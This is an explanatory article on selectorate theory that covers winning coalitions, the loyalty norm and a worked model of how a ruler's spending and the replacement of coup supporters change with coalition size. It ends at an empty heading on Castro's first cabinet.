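# Selectorate theory and the shrinking winning coalition after a seizure of power

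## What are the selectorate and the winning coalition?

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how rulers stay in office. It holds that the number of people whose support a ruler needs, and the number who could have supplied that support instead, largely explain how the ruler spends money and how long the ruler lasts. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James D. Morrow, Randolph M. Siverson and Alastair Smith, political scientists working in the United States, developed it in the late 1990s. Scholars of authoritarian politics had already used the word "selectorate", as Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson recount in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical review of the theory.

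The four published two articles in 1999. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* linked a country's institutions to its leaders' ability to keep office and to its policy failures. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* applied the same reasoning to war, arguing that leaders who depend on many supporters have more to lose from a defeat and so put more resources into winning. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) presented a general version of the model, followed by the book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The book tries to explain why leaders who produce peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since extended the theory to revolutions in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008) and to coups, rebellions and purges in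 *Political Succession* (2017).

The theory assumes that rulers want first to stay in office and then to control as much government revenue as possible at their own discretion. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) still state the assumption this way in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*. The assumption also fits rulers who aren't seeking personal wealth. A ruler who wants to build railways or spread a religion has to hold office to do it, and can spend the money left after paying supporters on that project instead of keeping it.

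What the assumption does rule out is a leader who would knowingly give up power for the good of the country. The Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022) is the transcript of a discussion with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith at Harvard, where the moderator, José Morales-Arilla, granted that the logic probably fits most cases but said it leaves very little room for leaders who want to democratise. Such leaders exist. One can reply that they tend not to last: autocrats who spend on the public at the expense of their cronies should lose office sooner, so the rulers one actually finds in power are mostly those who behave as if survival came first. (This is itself a prediction of the theory, which makes the reply a little circular.)

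### The four groups

In the 2008 article Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe any country as a set of four nested groups:

- **Residents (N):** everyone who lives there.
- **The selectorate (S):** the residents who have a real say in choosing the ruler and a chance of joining the winning coalition.
- **The winning coalition (W):** the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power.
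- **The ruler (L):** a single leader or a small leadership.

The letters S and W stand both for the groups and for their sizes. Residents outside the selectorate are the disenfranchised.

People belong to the selectorate if they have what the book calls the "qualities or characteristics institutionally required to choose the government's leadership". In a modern democracy these are citizenship and age. Elsewhere they have been noble birth, military rank or party membership. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of England in April 1199, when the selectorate consisted only of the 197 barons and the pope, who chose Richard I's successor from three candidates. The paper places the Soviet Union at the other extreme, since almost any citizen there had some chance, if a tiny one, of rising to political prominence.

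Members of the selectorate have only a chance of being in the winning coalition. That chance may be as high as one in two in a democracy, but it can be barely above zero in a dictatorship.

Unlike the rest of the selectorate, members of the winning coalition share in rewards that nobody else receives, and they can bring down the ruler if enough of them defect to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, but the Republican Guard and his kinsmen from Tikrit kept him in power. In the Congo under King Leopold, the coalition was the Force Publique, the armed body that ran his extraction of the colony's wealth.

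Coalitions are much larger in democracies, but they can still be less than half the voters. Bill Clinton won in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, and strictly needed only a little more than George Bush's 38 percent. A prime minister needs the support of no more than a quarter of the voters if half the members of parliament are enough to keep the government in office and each member needs at most half the votes in a district.

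### Private goods, public goods and the $1,000 example

Rulers reward supporters with private goods and public goods. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies, well-paid posts and protection from prosecution, go only to coalition members. Public goods benefit everyone and include national security, the rule of law and public health.

Most policies provide both public and private goods. An army protects the whole country and enriches whoever wins the contracts. The 2002 article takes a subtler example from the political scientist Robert Bates, who studied farm policy in Africa. Many governments there bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then kept production going with cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. These subsidies let governments choose which farmers to help, whereas a higher price would have helped them all. Selectorate theory treats each policy as some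 quantity of public goods plus some quantity of private ones.

Whether a ruler should spend on public or private goods depends on the number of essential supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this with a ruler who has $1,000. If the ruler spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets something worth $20. If there are ten essential supporters, the same $1,000 would give each of them $100 in private goods, which they would much prefer. With a hundred, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. On these figures, the preference switches at fifty supporters, where an equal share is worth exactly $20.

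The number of residents does not affect the ruler's choice. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million altogether, but a ruler who answers to ten of them would still do better to give those ten the $1,000. This is because each extra supporter makes private goods more expensive, while a public good costs the same however many of its beneficiaries are in the coalition.

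Unlike in the example, where the choice is all-or-nothing, rulers in the full model buy a mixture of private and public goods that shifts towards public goods as W grows. They spend only as much as they need to match what a rival could credibly offer.

### Why two numbers

Selectorate theory describes a government by the size of W and by W/S, the coalition as a share of the pool it comes from. Familiar kinds of government differ on these two measures.

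| | Selectorate | Winning coalition | W | W/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | All enfranchised citizens | The voters needed to win and keep office | Large | High, up to about one half |
| One-party state | Party members, or nearly all adults | A few senior party and security figures | Small | Very low |
| Monarchy | The nobility or the royal family | The part of the court the ruler relies on | Small | Fairly high |
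| Junta | Senior officers | The officers whose units keep the junta in power | Small | Fairly high |

The ratio of the winning coalition to the selectorate affects supporters' loyalty even when the coalition's size stays the same. Suppose that a candidate for the English throne in 1199 needed a bare majority, 100 of the 198, and that a dictator also needs 100 supporters but can pick them from ten million people. A baron who changed sides had roughly an even chance of a place in the next king's coalition. The dictator's minister has one chance in 100,000, and so has far more reason to stay loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this reluctance to defect the loyalty norm, and in their model it is a major factor in how much a leader must spend to keep supporters.

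The one-party row is ambiguous. The 2002 article treats party membership as the requirement for entering the selectorate of a single-party state, whereas the 2001 article includes nearly the whole Soviet electorate. W/S is tiny on either reading, but the two values could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the authors' examples do not settle which is right.

The two numbers also do not define democracy or dictatorship. Under the theory, we should expect a ruler with a large coalition to provide a free press and independent courts, but these are not part of what makes the coalition large. The authors admit that reducing every constitution to two numbers sacrifices detail, but it gives them a scale that can register changes within a type of regime. If a dictator who needed five hundred supporters now needs fifty, W has fallen by nine tenths, even though a list of regime types would still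 class the country as a dictatorship.

### Essential supporters and the state's workforce

W, the size of the winning coalition, is far smaller than the number of people a government needs in order to function. Governments need tax collectors and border guards, for example, but most of these people are outside the coalition.

Whether someone belongs to the winning coalition (W) depends on whether their defection would help bring the ruler down before the ruler could replace them. A conscript who guards a bridge may do necessary work, but if he deserts, his sergeant posts another conscript there by evening. The commander of the garrison outside the capital is probably in W, because if he keeps his troops in barracks on the night a rival moves, the ruler may be gone by morning. An officer of the same rank in a remote province may well be outside it.

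In the theory, coalition members are essential to a ruler but also, in a system like the Soviet one, highly replaceable. Both can be true because replacing them takes time. A ruler needs W supporters at any given moment and cannot do without them during a challenge, but over a few quiet months can replace one general with another, and the generals know it.

Some members of W hold no state post. In many Indian constituencies, according to the 2001 article, a local patron can deliver a whole bloc of votes, so party leaders have to satisfy a few patrons and can worry less about the many voters. A prime minister therefore has to fear losing a patron's support. According to the book, Hamid Karzai's interim government in Afghanistan was similar, because he had to retain the support of a few tribal leaders drawn from a small pool.

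If every conscript refuses orders on the same day, the regime may well collapse. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2022 article, coups come from insiders and revolts from the masses, and the ruler has to watch for both, even when W is small. A small W means that on an ordinary day, with no uprising in sight, only a few people can end the ruler's career.

Treating W as a headcount is also a simplification because the 2002 model gives every coalition member equal weight and identical tastes, so a garrison commander counts for as much as a provincial party secretary. In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) object that by leaving out disagreements over policy "the model assumes away politics itself". Their evidence comes from East Asia, where narrow elites in South Korea, Taiwan, China and Vietnam presided over fast growth and large gains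 in welfare, outcomes the theory predicts for broad coalitions. They conclude that who is in the coalition matters at least as much as how many. This seems right about what supporters will ask for, but it does less to undermine the simpler idea that a ruler must keep the support of some particular set of people, which can be large or small.

### What a seizure of power does to the definitions

A seizure means taking power outside the existing rules. It can be a coup, in which insiders, usually backed by soldiers, remove the ruler, or a revolution from below. A leader who came to office by the rules can also seize power by taking over the state so that the rules can no longer remove him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observed in 2008 that few dictators voluntarily turn their countries into democracies, whereas many elected leaders have turned theirs into dictatorships. A parliament's vote to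 remove a prime minister is not a seizure, nor is a party committee's vote to remove its general secretary, even if the politics behind the vote are nasty.

The theory in its basic form has trouble with seizures of power. The 2002 model treats the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) as fixed features of a country, so a successful challenger needs as many supporters as the last ruler did, drawn from the same pool. This is reasonable for an election or an orderly succession, but a seizure breaks the institutions that determine who qualifies for the selectorate.

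An elected president's winning coalition is a large fraction of the voters. If he cancels the next election, he no longer needs their votes and depends instead on whichever generals, judges and police chiefs would have to enforce the cancellation. He may not know how many of them he needs, and they may not know either.

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson make a similar objection to the theory as a whole. They doubt that the two concepts are of much use in authoritarian systems where formal rules for changing rulers are missing or make no difference. Their doubt is fair if one hopes to identify the selectorate (S) from a constitution. The winning coalition (W) is easier to apply because one can ask whose defection would bring the ruler down this week without consulting any written rule, though outsiders would struggle to estimate how many people that is. S is harder to determine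 because it depends on whom this ruler or the next would be willing and able to take on as a supporter, which may be unknown in the first months of a new regime.

The people who carried out the seizure were essential at the time. The new ruler can influence whether they remain essential, because he has some power to set the new rules.

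## How does coalition size shape what a ruler spends, and on whom?

A new ruler with some power to set the rules has reason to ask what each possible coalition would cost. In their 2002 model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) as given, then calculate how much revenue a ruler must spend to survive, how much of that goes on public goods, and how much the ruler can keep. Comparing the results for different values of W shows how much changing the coalition's size would save or cost the ruler.

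### One round of the game

The players are a ruler, a challenger and the S members of the selectorate. The government has revenue R, which stays the same from round to round. Each round has three steps:

1. The ruler chooses a coalition, an amount of public goods and a private payment for each coalition member. The ruler keeps any revenue left over.
2. The challenger, having seen this, chooses a rival coalition and makes an offer of the same kind out of the same revenue.
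3. Every member of the selectorate picks one of the two, all at once, and the winner carries out the offer.

The ruler loses office only if fewer than W members of the ruler's coalition stay loyal and at least W people back the challenger in the same round. The game has no final round. A ruler who survives faces a new challenger in the next round, and whoever loses leaves the game permanently.

Besides money, the model includes affinity, which is how much a ruler likes or trusts a particular supporter. Formally, it is a benefit to the supporter, who gains something from having a friend or political ally in office. Everyone knows the present ruler's affinities, but a challenger's become known only once the challenger has taken office. In the model, affinity is always too small to outweigh money, but it settles who gets a place in the coalition when many people would do the job equally well.

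The ruler recruits exactly W people, the ones with the highest affinity. An extra supporter would cost money without adding protection, because the challenger has to assemble W people anyway and could include two of the ruler's supporters instead of one.

Suppose W is 100. The challenger approaches the ruler's least attached supporter and 99 people from outside the coalition. Those 99 are easy to win over because they currently get no private goods, so the outcome depends on the one insider. If that insider defects, the ruler has only 99 supporters left and loses power.

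### The loyalty norm

The challenger can always outbid the ruler in the current round by promising to spend all of R and keep nothing. If there were only one round, the ruler would have to spend all of R too. The ruler can spend less because the insider also cares about later rounds.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit next round is worth relative to the same benefit now. With δ = 0.9, a benefit due next round is worth 90 percent as much, and one due the round after is worth 81 percent. A benefit that arrives every round forever, starting today, is worth 1/(1−δ) times a single instalment, or ten times when δ is 0.9.

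The challenger cannot make a binding promise about those later rounds. The model's solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which everyone does the best they can from each point onwards, and past promises and favours matter only if they change the current situation. Once in office, the challenger is in the same position as the old ruler and behaves the same way, cutting spending from R to the minimum needed for survival and filling the coalition with the W people of highest affinity.

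The people who brought the challenger to power, the transitional coalition, have no special claim to a place in the long-term coalition that follows. Nobody knows the challenger's affinities beforehand and every ranking is equally likely, so a defector has the same chance of a lasting place as anyone else in the selectorate. That chance is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

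An insider compares a moderate income that will continue with one large payment from the challenger, followed by only a chance of more private goods. The ruler does not need to match that payment, only the overall value of the challenger's best credible offer, in which later private goods count for only W/S of their value. This discount reflects the loyalty norm. A small W strengthens the norm by lowering the odds of a later place in the coalition and by increasing what an excluded insider loses, since most of an insider's benefits then come as private goods. A large S only lowers the odds.

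*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago teaching slides, illustrates the discount with a one-round version of the model. It assumes that there are only private goods and that each additional dollar is worth the same to the person who receives it. The challenger can divide revenue R among W people, but each of the S members of the selectorate has only a W/S chance of being one of them, so the offer is worth R/S to each. The ruler can match it by paying R/S to each of W insiders, for a total of R × W/S, so a ruler whose coalition is a tenth of the selectorate needs to spend a tenth of the revenue.

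The slides also add a single public good with a fixed price. The ruler provides it only if the price is below W, while the challenger offers it whenever the price is below S. If the price is between W and S, the challenger promises a public good that they would drop once in office. This result depends on the slides' assumption that the challenger's backers are unsure of even their first payment, which makes private promises nearly worthless in a large selectorate. The 2002 model guarantees the first payment and leaves only the later ones in doubt, and there the challenger offers the same mix as the ruler.

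### The survival condition

Four quantities are enough to write the insider's choice down:

- **R** is the government's revenue each round.
- **m** is what the ruler spends each round on public and private goods together.
- **v(m,W)** is the benefit an insider gets when the ruler spends m in the best way for a coalition of W people.
- **u(m,W)** is the benefit an outsider gets from the same spending, which comes from the public goods alone.

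An insider who stays loyal receives v(m,W) every round. The total value is

v(m,W) / (1−δ)

An insider who defects gets the benefit of the whole revenue once, then an insider's benefits with probability W/S and an outsider's otherwise:

v(R,W) + [δ/(1−δ)] × [(W/S)·v(m,W) + (1−W/S)·u(m,W)]

The ruler wants to spend as little as possible, so spends just enough to make the two equal. Multiplying both by (1−δ) and collecting terms gives the condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published, rearranged here and with affinities close to zero:

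**(1−δ)·v(R,W) = (1−δW/S)·v(m,W) − δ(1−W/S)·u(m,W)**

The model uses general benefit functions, and the proofs establish only the directions of change. Spending m rises with W and R, and falls as S or δ rises.

Calculating quantities requires a specific benefit function. The solution and figures below are this reference's own calculation from the published condition, using √x + √g, where x is the amount of public goods and g is the private payment to each insider. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used the same square roots in their 2008 article. Square roots build in diminishing returns, so four times as much of a good is worth only twice as much to the person who gets it.

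If a unit of public goods costs p, total spending is px + Wg = m. The best mix for insiders gives the same extra benefit per dollar on each kind of good:

1/(2p√x) = 1/(2W√g), and so p√x = W√g

Substituting this into the budget gives px = m × W/(W+p), so public goods take a share W/(W+p) of spending. When W equals p, the ruler splits spending evenly between public and private goods.

The same fraction links outsiders' benefits to insiders'. An outsider gets √x, while an insider gets √x + √g, which equals √x × (W+p)/W. So u(m,W) is W/(W+p) times v(m,W). Both benefits also grow with the square root of spending, which means that v(m,W) divided by v(R,W) is √(m/R). Dividing the whole survival condition by v(R,W) then leaves

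√(m/R) × [1 − δW/S − δ(1−W/S)·W/(W+p)] = 1−δ

and therefore

**m/R = [ (1−δ) / (1 − δW/S − δ(1−W/S)·W/(W+p)) ]²**

The quantity W/S + (1−W/S)·W/(W+p) is the fraction of an insider's benefits that a defector can expect to keep after the change of ruler. If we call this fraction F, the formula becomes m/R = [(1−δ)/(1−δF)]². When F is close to 1, defectors lose almost nothing by leaving, so the ruler has to spend nearly everything. As F falls towards zero, the ruler can keep insiders loyal cheaply.

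### Four coalitions compared

The table uses a selectorate of one million, δ = 0.9 and p = 1,000. The dollar amounts are based on revenue of $1 billion a round.

| W | Share of revenue spent | Share of spending on public goods | Public goods | Pay per insider | Kept by the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 95% | 99.6% | $945 million | $15 | $52 million |
| 10,000 | 31% | 91% | $277 million | $2,800 | $695 million |
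| 1,000 | 3.3% | 50% | $17 million | $16,600 | $967 million |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9% | $1.1 million | $108,000 | $988 million |

Total spending falls by a factof about 80 from the top row to the bottom, while the pay of each insider rises by a factor of about 7,000. The regime in the bottom row spends only about a penny of every dollar on loyalty, but its generals are so rich that a visitor to the capital might think it spends lavishly.

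As the coalition shrinks, public goods lose most of their funding before payments to insiders dominate the budget. At W = 10,000, public goods still make up 91 percent of what the ruler spends, but the amount spent on them has already fallen by about 70 percent. The ruler keeps most of the difference. In this range, a government's published budget could look quite public-spirited to people who didn't know how much revenue was missing from it.

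In the bottom row, the challenger could give each backer about $9 million at once, yet the ruler keeps their support with $108,000 each per round. That is enough mainly because a defector has only one chance in 10,000 of a lasting place in the coalition, and because the model values money by its square root, so a windfall 84 times the usual pay is worth only about nine times as much. If insiders valued every dollar equally and there were only private goods, the ruler would have to spend about 10 percent of revenue instead of 1.2 percent. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust. They also depend on the price p, which determines the coalition size at which public and private goods take equal shares, and no one has measured p for a real country.

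The ordering is less sensitive to δ than the percentages are. With δ lowered to 0.5, the ruler spends 99, 84, 44 and 27 percent of revenue in the four rows. Spending in the bottom rows is much higher than it was with the larger δ, but it still falls as W shrinks.

That comparison also shows the model's oddest result, which is that patient supporters get less. For W = 1,000, the ruler spends 44 percent of revenue when δ is 0.5, 3.3 percent when it is 0.9 and only 0.04 percent when it is 0.99. The ruler's advantage over a challenger lies in future rewards. Impatient insiders care mostly about the challenger's windfall, so the ruler has to come closer to matching it, whereas patient ones care more about keeping their place and will accept little today to keep it. This result differs from much of the literature on cooperation, which treats patience as helpful because people who value the future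 have more reason to keep their bargains. An insider who doubts that the regime or the country's wealth will last counts as impatient here.

Enlarging the selectorate also saves the ruler money, but with diminishing returns. With a winning coalition (W) of 100 and a selectorate of 200, roughly a junta, the ruler must spend 3.9 percent of revenue. This falls to 1.4 percent with a selectorate of 1,000 and 1.2 percent with one of a million. The share going to public goods stays at 9 percent throughout. A king or junta leader could therefore gain a good deal by widening the pool of possible supporters, but someone who seizes power in a country with a mass electorate already has nearly all of that advantage and can save much more only by shrinking W.

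### What the spending looks like

Nineteenth-century Britain moved in the opposite direction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take the case from a study by the political scientist Gary Cox. At the start of the century, some electoral districts had only a handful of voters, and much of the House of Commons' business was bills that individual members proposed for particular constituents. Reform acts then enlarged the electorate and evened out the districts. Members now had too many voters to reward one by one, so bribery and private members' bills declined, and general policies proposed by the government replaced them.

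Private goods need not appear in a budget. According to selectorate theory, a ruler with a small coalition gains little from rooting out corruption and may encourage it as a form of pay, particularly where the state is bad at collecting taxes. Letting a customs chief keep what he takes at the port is easier than taxing the importers and paying him a salary. The ruler's own theft is another kind of corruption, and by far the largest in the table.

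Taxes follow a similar logic, although the 2002 model treats revenue as fixed and the tax argument is only a sketch. High taxes discourage work and shrink the economy. When the coalition includes much of the population, its members bear that loss, so the ruler keeps taxes low. A ruler with a small coalition can set taxes to maximize revenue, then exempt or compensate its few members.

Laboratory experiments give some support to the theory's basic incentives. In *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2014) found that leaders invested more in public goods under democratic rules than under autocratic ones. Citizens did better on average under democratic rules, while leaders earned more under autocratic ones. In a second experiment, reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2015) had leaders play a game against another group, distribute the winnings within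 their own group and then stand for re-selection. Leaders who needed large coalitions relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed small ones were more likely to pay particular people. People who had supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not, but supporters of large-coalition leaders got no such advantage.

That last finding is the more valuable one, because the loyalty norm depends on insiders expecting their place to bring them more in future. Leaders with small coalitions also kept more for themselves as the rounds went on. However, the experimenter fixed the rules, and the stakes were those of a laboratory. The results suggest that people respond to coalition size roughly as the model predicts when they know what it is, but most participants in a coup don't know.

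### What rulers and outsiders want

If rulers could choose W and S, they would make W small and S large. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that means an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. With universal suffrage, millions of people might conceivably rise into the coalition, and rigging ensures that the ruler never needs more than a few of them. On this view, a sham election is useful to a dictator even if everyone knows who will win, because it reminds insiders how many others could replace them.

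People outside the winning coalition receive only public goods, so they want a large coalition (W). They also want a small selectorate (S), which is harder to believe. In the model, they have this preference whether or not they can vote. If W stays at 100 while S grows from 200 to a million, a new voter has almost no chance of joining the coalition. Existing members become cheaper to keep, and spending on public goods falls by more than two thirds.

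Extending the vote can still be a good idea. In Britain, W grew along with the electorate, and on the table's figures the benefit of a larger W far outweighs the harm from a larger S. But outsiders should judge a new ruler's constitution by how many people's support the ruler will need, and they can learn very little about that from a promise of votes for all. Insiders face a tradeoff, because a smaller coalition brings them higher pay but fewer public goods.

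The preferences also matter for how long rulers last, but the model's equations can't show this because the ruler survives every challenge in equilibrium, whatever W is. The authors go beyond the model and suggest that discretionary resources are a reserve that a ruler can spend on supporters in a crisis. A ruler with a small coalition has a bigger reserve and fewer supporters to spend it on. This is plausible, though the reserve may be less useful to a ruler who has already moved the money abroad.

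### Which assumptions matter most

In the model, all coalition members count equally and receive the same amount. In reality, the few who could bring the ruler down almost alone can presumably demand more, so the $108,000 in the table is best read as an average.

A challenger in the model must also have W supporters ready before the ruler can fall. Plotters in a real coup may only need to break up the existing coalition and can form the next one afterwards. The authors considered dropping this requirement, in which case the ruler would recruit more than W people so that a challenger had to win over several of them at once. The effects of W and S on spending would remain much the same. A cautious ruler might therefore keep spare supporters. Dismissing them would be a purge but not a contraction, because the ruler would still need the same number of supporters.

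The results for W and S reverse when W is more than half of S. If a challenger needs 80 supporters out of 100, the ruler can survive by keeping just 21, because that leaves the challenger at most 79. Raising W in such a system therefore lets the ruler satisfy fewer people. The survival condition and the table apply only when W is no more than about half of S, which the authors think is true of most political systems.

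Another difficulty in applying the model to democracies is that it assumes each member of the selectorate chooses as if that one choice could decide the outcome. This is reasonable for a general who is one of a hundred essential supporters, but rather implausible for a voter who is one of 250,000.

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, challenge the large-coalition predictions more directly, arguing that they rest on a few modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Without those choices, it is no longer clear that leaders of more inclusive regimes will rely on public goods, although they may provide more club goods, which benefit a whole group and exclude everyone else, such as a subsidy for all farmers or a tax break for all homeowners. This seems a fair description of many democratic budgets, and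 it makes the 99.6 percent in the table's top row look unrealistic. The criticism matters less at the bottom of the table, where a ruler with a hundred supporters has little need for anything as broad as a club good. Arena and Nicoletti still want to keep the size of the winning coalition at the centre of the theory.

For a ruler who has just seized power, the model's most doubtful assumption is that current insiders are certain to keep their places. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) cites Stalin, Mao, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein, whose closest supporters had good reason to doubt that they would keep theirs. Zeilberger solves the model again for insiders who are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a challenger. The loyalty discount then vanishes, because both sides offer the same chance of a place in the coalition from the next round onwards.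 The ruler therefore has to match the challenger's full offer today and keeps nothing.

Real cases should fall between certainty and complete doubt, and the square-root version of the model can give a rough idea of the cost. If W is 1,000 and an insider expects only an even chance of being in the ruler's coalition in any later round, the ruler must spend 9.5 percent of revenue instead of 3.3 percent. With W at 250,000, the same doubt raises spending only from 95 to 98 percent, which agrees with Zeilberger's finding that the effect fades as the coalition grows.

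The result only partly fits purge-prone dictators. They ran corrupt regimes with plenty of private rewards, but under the model they should also have provided more public goods, and Zeilberger concedes that Stalin and Amin seem to contradict this. One explanation Zeilberger offers is that their potential challengers were too weak to make a serious offer. If so, terror had removed the competition that the model depends on.

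Supporters are probably least sure of keeping their places when a ruler is new. In the 2002 model, a new ruler's affinities become known as soon as the ruler takes office, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accept that in reality people take years to learn them, and that an autocrat's supporters cannot be sure of their places until then. A ruler who has just seized power should therefore have to spend more on loyalty than an established one with a coalition of the same size.

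## Why are the people who helped a ruler seize power often replaced?

A new ruler's supporters have reason to doubt their future, because the ruler did not choose them freely. A plotter forming a transitional coalition needs enough people to bring down the government and cannot be choosy about who they are. If the commander of the tank regiment nearest the palace will join, the plotter accepts him, even if the two loathe each other. After the seizure, the ruler controls the revenue and can recruit from the whole selectorate. He still needs someone to command the regiment, but he could promote the deputy, whom he may trust more because they come from the same town.

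A ruler may replace some of the people who helped in the coup with others the ruler likes and trusts more, without changing the size of the coalition. For example, a ruler who needs a hundred supporters both on the night of the coup and a year later may replace forty of them in between.

The plotter might persuade the commander to join by promising a permanent place, but, as in the basic model, the promise would not be binding once the plotter took office. No court will enforce it against someone who has just overturned the constitution. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024), a survey of research on dictatorships, describes the general problem that a ruler who faces few constraints also has few ways to make a promise believable.

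Their survey describes two partial remedies. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, a leader accepts limits on his own power, and his lieutenants back him only while he respects them. In another, by Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer, members of a ruling party learn when the leadership seizes a fellow member's property and can defend one another, whereas outsiders never hear of each other's losses. Both remedies depend on supporters finding out about a broken promise and acting together. A few officers who share a barracks can perhaps do that, but people recruited secretly, one at a time, mostly can't.

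### Learning whom to trust

The original theory assumes that a new ruler's affinities become known at once, which implies an immediate and often drastic reshuffle. With a coalition of 100 and a selectorate of a million, almost everyone who took part in the seizure would lose their place in the coalition by the second round. Hardly any real ruler behaves like that. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith kept this assumption in 2008, though they added that a ruler sometimes gains by concealing the full ranking of possible supporters.

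*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) assumes instead that the ruler learns gradually, because both sides hide what they think. A ruler who still depends on a supporter gains nothing by revealing a plan to drop him, and so reassures everyone until the dismissal. Supporters say whatever they think the ruler wants to hear.

Each round of their model begins with the ruler setting spending on public and private goods. The public then decides whether to revolt, and the coalition decides whether to keep the ruler. If the ruler survives, there is a chance to learn about the supporters, who come in only two kinds: those the ruler would want to keep and those the ruler would want to replace. The ruler replaces anyone who turns out to be of the second kind. Four symbols describe the process:

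- **t** is the number of rounds the ruler has already survived, starting from zero.
- **a₀** is the share of people, at the outset, whom the ruler would want to keep.
- **q** is the chance that the ruler recognises an unwanted supporter in any one round.
- **r_t** is the chance that a supporter loses his place at the end of round t.

The ruler never mistakes a wanted supporter for an unwanted one. An unwanted supporter escapes notice for t rounds with probability (1−q)^t. Among the people who have escaped so far, the wanted and the unwanted therefore stand in the proportion a₀ to (1−a₀)(1−q)^t. Multiplying the unwanted share by q gives the risk of replacement:

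**r_t = q(1−a₀)(1−q)^t / [a₀ + (1−a₀)(1−q)^t]**

Suppose that the ruler would want to keep half of all supporters (a₀ = 0.5) and recognises three in ten of the others each round (q = 0.3). The last column of the table shows the value of a place in the coalition from the next round onwards, measured in rounds of pay. The calculation uses a discount factor of 0.9 and assumes that pay is constant, the ruler stays in power and anyone who is dropped gets nothing. A completely secure place would be worth 9.

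| Rounds survived | Share of coalition the ruler wants | Risk of replacement | Original members still there | Value of future pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 100% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 9.9% | 75% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 86% | 4.3% | 58% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.8% | 51% | 8.8 |

Half of the original members eventually lose their places, and more than four fifths of those departures happen in the first five rounds. The model does not specify how long a round lasts, so the table does not show whether this early period of high risk lasts months or years.

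The table also assumes that the ruler has watched potential recruits for as long as existing members, so a newcomer is as safe as a veteran. If recruits were instead complete strangers to the ruler, the average risk would be 6.7 percent after five rounds and 3 percent after ten, because some replacements would turn out to be mistakes. Newcomers would also face a higher risk than veterans. A ruler who promotes relatives and old comrades probably fits the published model better.

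If q is 1, the ruler recognises every unwanted supporter in the first round. This resembles the original theory, but an early supporter's chance of lasting is a₀, or one half here, rather than W/S, which could be one in ten thousand. The ruler in the original theory looks for the best hundred people in the country, while the ruler in the 2026 model accepts any hundred who are good enough. This is more believable, but it means that the size of the selectorate no longer affects the risk of replacement. The 2026 model explains when supporters feel safe, but the older model is still needed to explain why a ruler can pay supporters less when there are many possible substitutes.

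### Why new rulers pay more

A supporter deciding whether to keep the ruler adds this round's payments to the value of what should follow, subtracts any dissatisfaction with how the ruler is doing otherwise, and compares the result with what a change of ruler would bring. Melnick and colleagues write the future part as

y_t = δ[(1−r_t)·Y_{t+1} + r_t·γ]

where δ is the discount factor, Y_{t+1} is the value of being in the coalition at the start of the next round, and γ is the value of having been dropped. When r_t is high, y_t is low, and the ruler has to make up the difference with payments now. As r_t falls, survivors have more to lose from a change of ruler, and the ruler can pay them less.

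When supporters become more loyal, the ruler cuts their payments, but by less than their loyalty would allow. The ruler therefore keeps more money and is also more likely to stay in power. This makes an established ruler in this model safer and stingier than a new one. Loyal supporters are also more willing to put down a revolt, which discourages the public from starting one, so public goods become less useful for keeping people quiet. The paper's data from 165 countries show small effects of tenure in the expected direction.

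γ, which reflects what happens to dismissed supporters, matters a great deal. In a democracy, dismissal may mean losing a subsidy. In the Soviet Union, 40 people joined the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, between 1919 and 1952, and only one left it and survived the period, according to Egorov and Sonin. The Politburo ordered the execution of 17 of its members. In the 2026 model, such treatment makes a new ruler's position more expensive, because a supporter who expects a 15 percent chance of dismissal cares whether that means being sent to an embassy abroad or being shot. A ruler might still find the fear worthwhile if it stops people from plotting, but the model doesn't include that effect.

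Supporters may also judge from their payments whether a purge is coming. In the Growth Lab discussion, Bueno de Mesquita said that a ruler may overpay supporters out of uncertainty, but that the excess should then shrink as the ruler learns. If it doesn't, he said, supporters can expect a purge, and some may plot a coup to avoid it. Supporters would therefore find early generosity hard to interpret.

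The model assigns a fixed value to a change of ruler for coalition members. It does not account for the fact that a successful rival would also start at round zero, with a coalition full of people he did not choose. An established ruler's supporters would exchange a risk of under 1 percent a round for one of perhaps 15 percent. This probably strengthens the paper's conclusion about established rulers, but it does not help a ruler in the first weeks after a coup, because his supporters would face much the same uncertainty under either leader.

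### Castro's first cabinet

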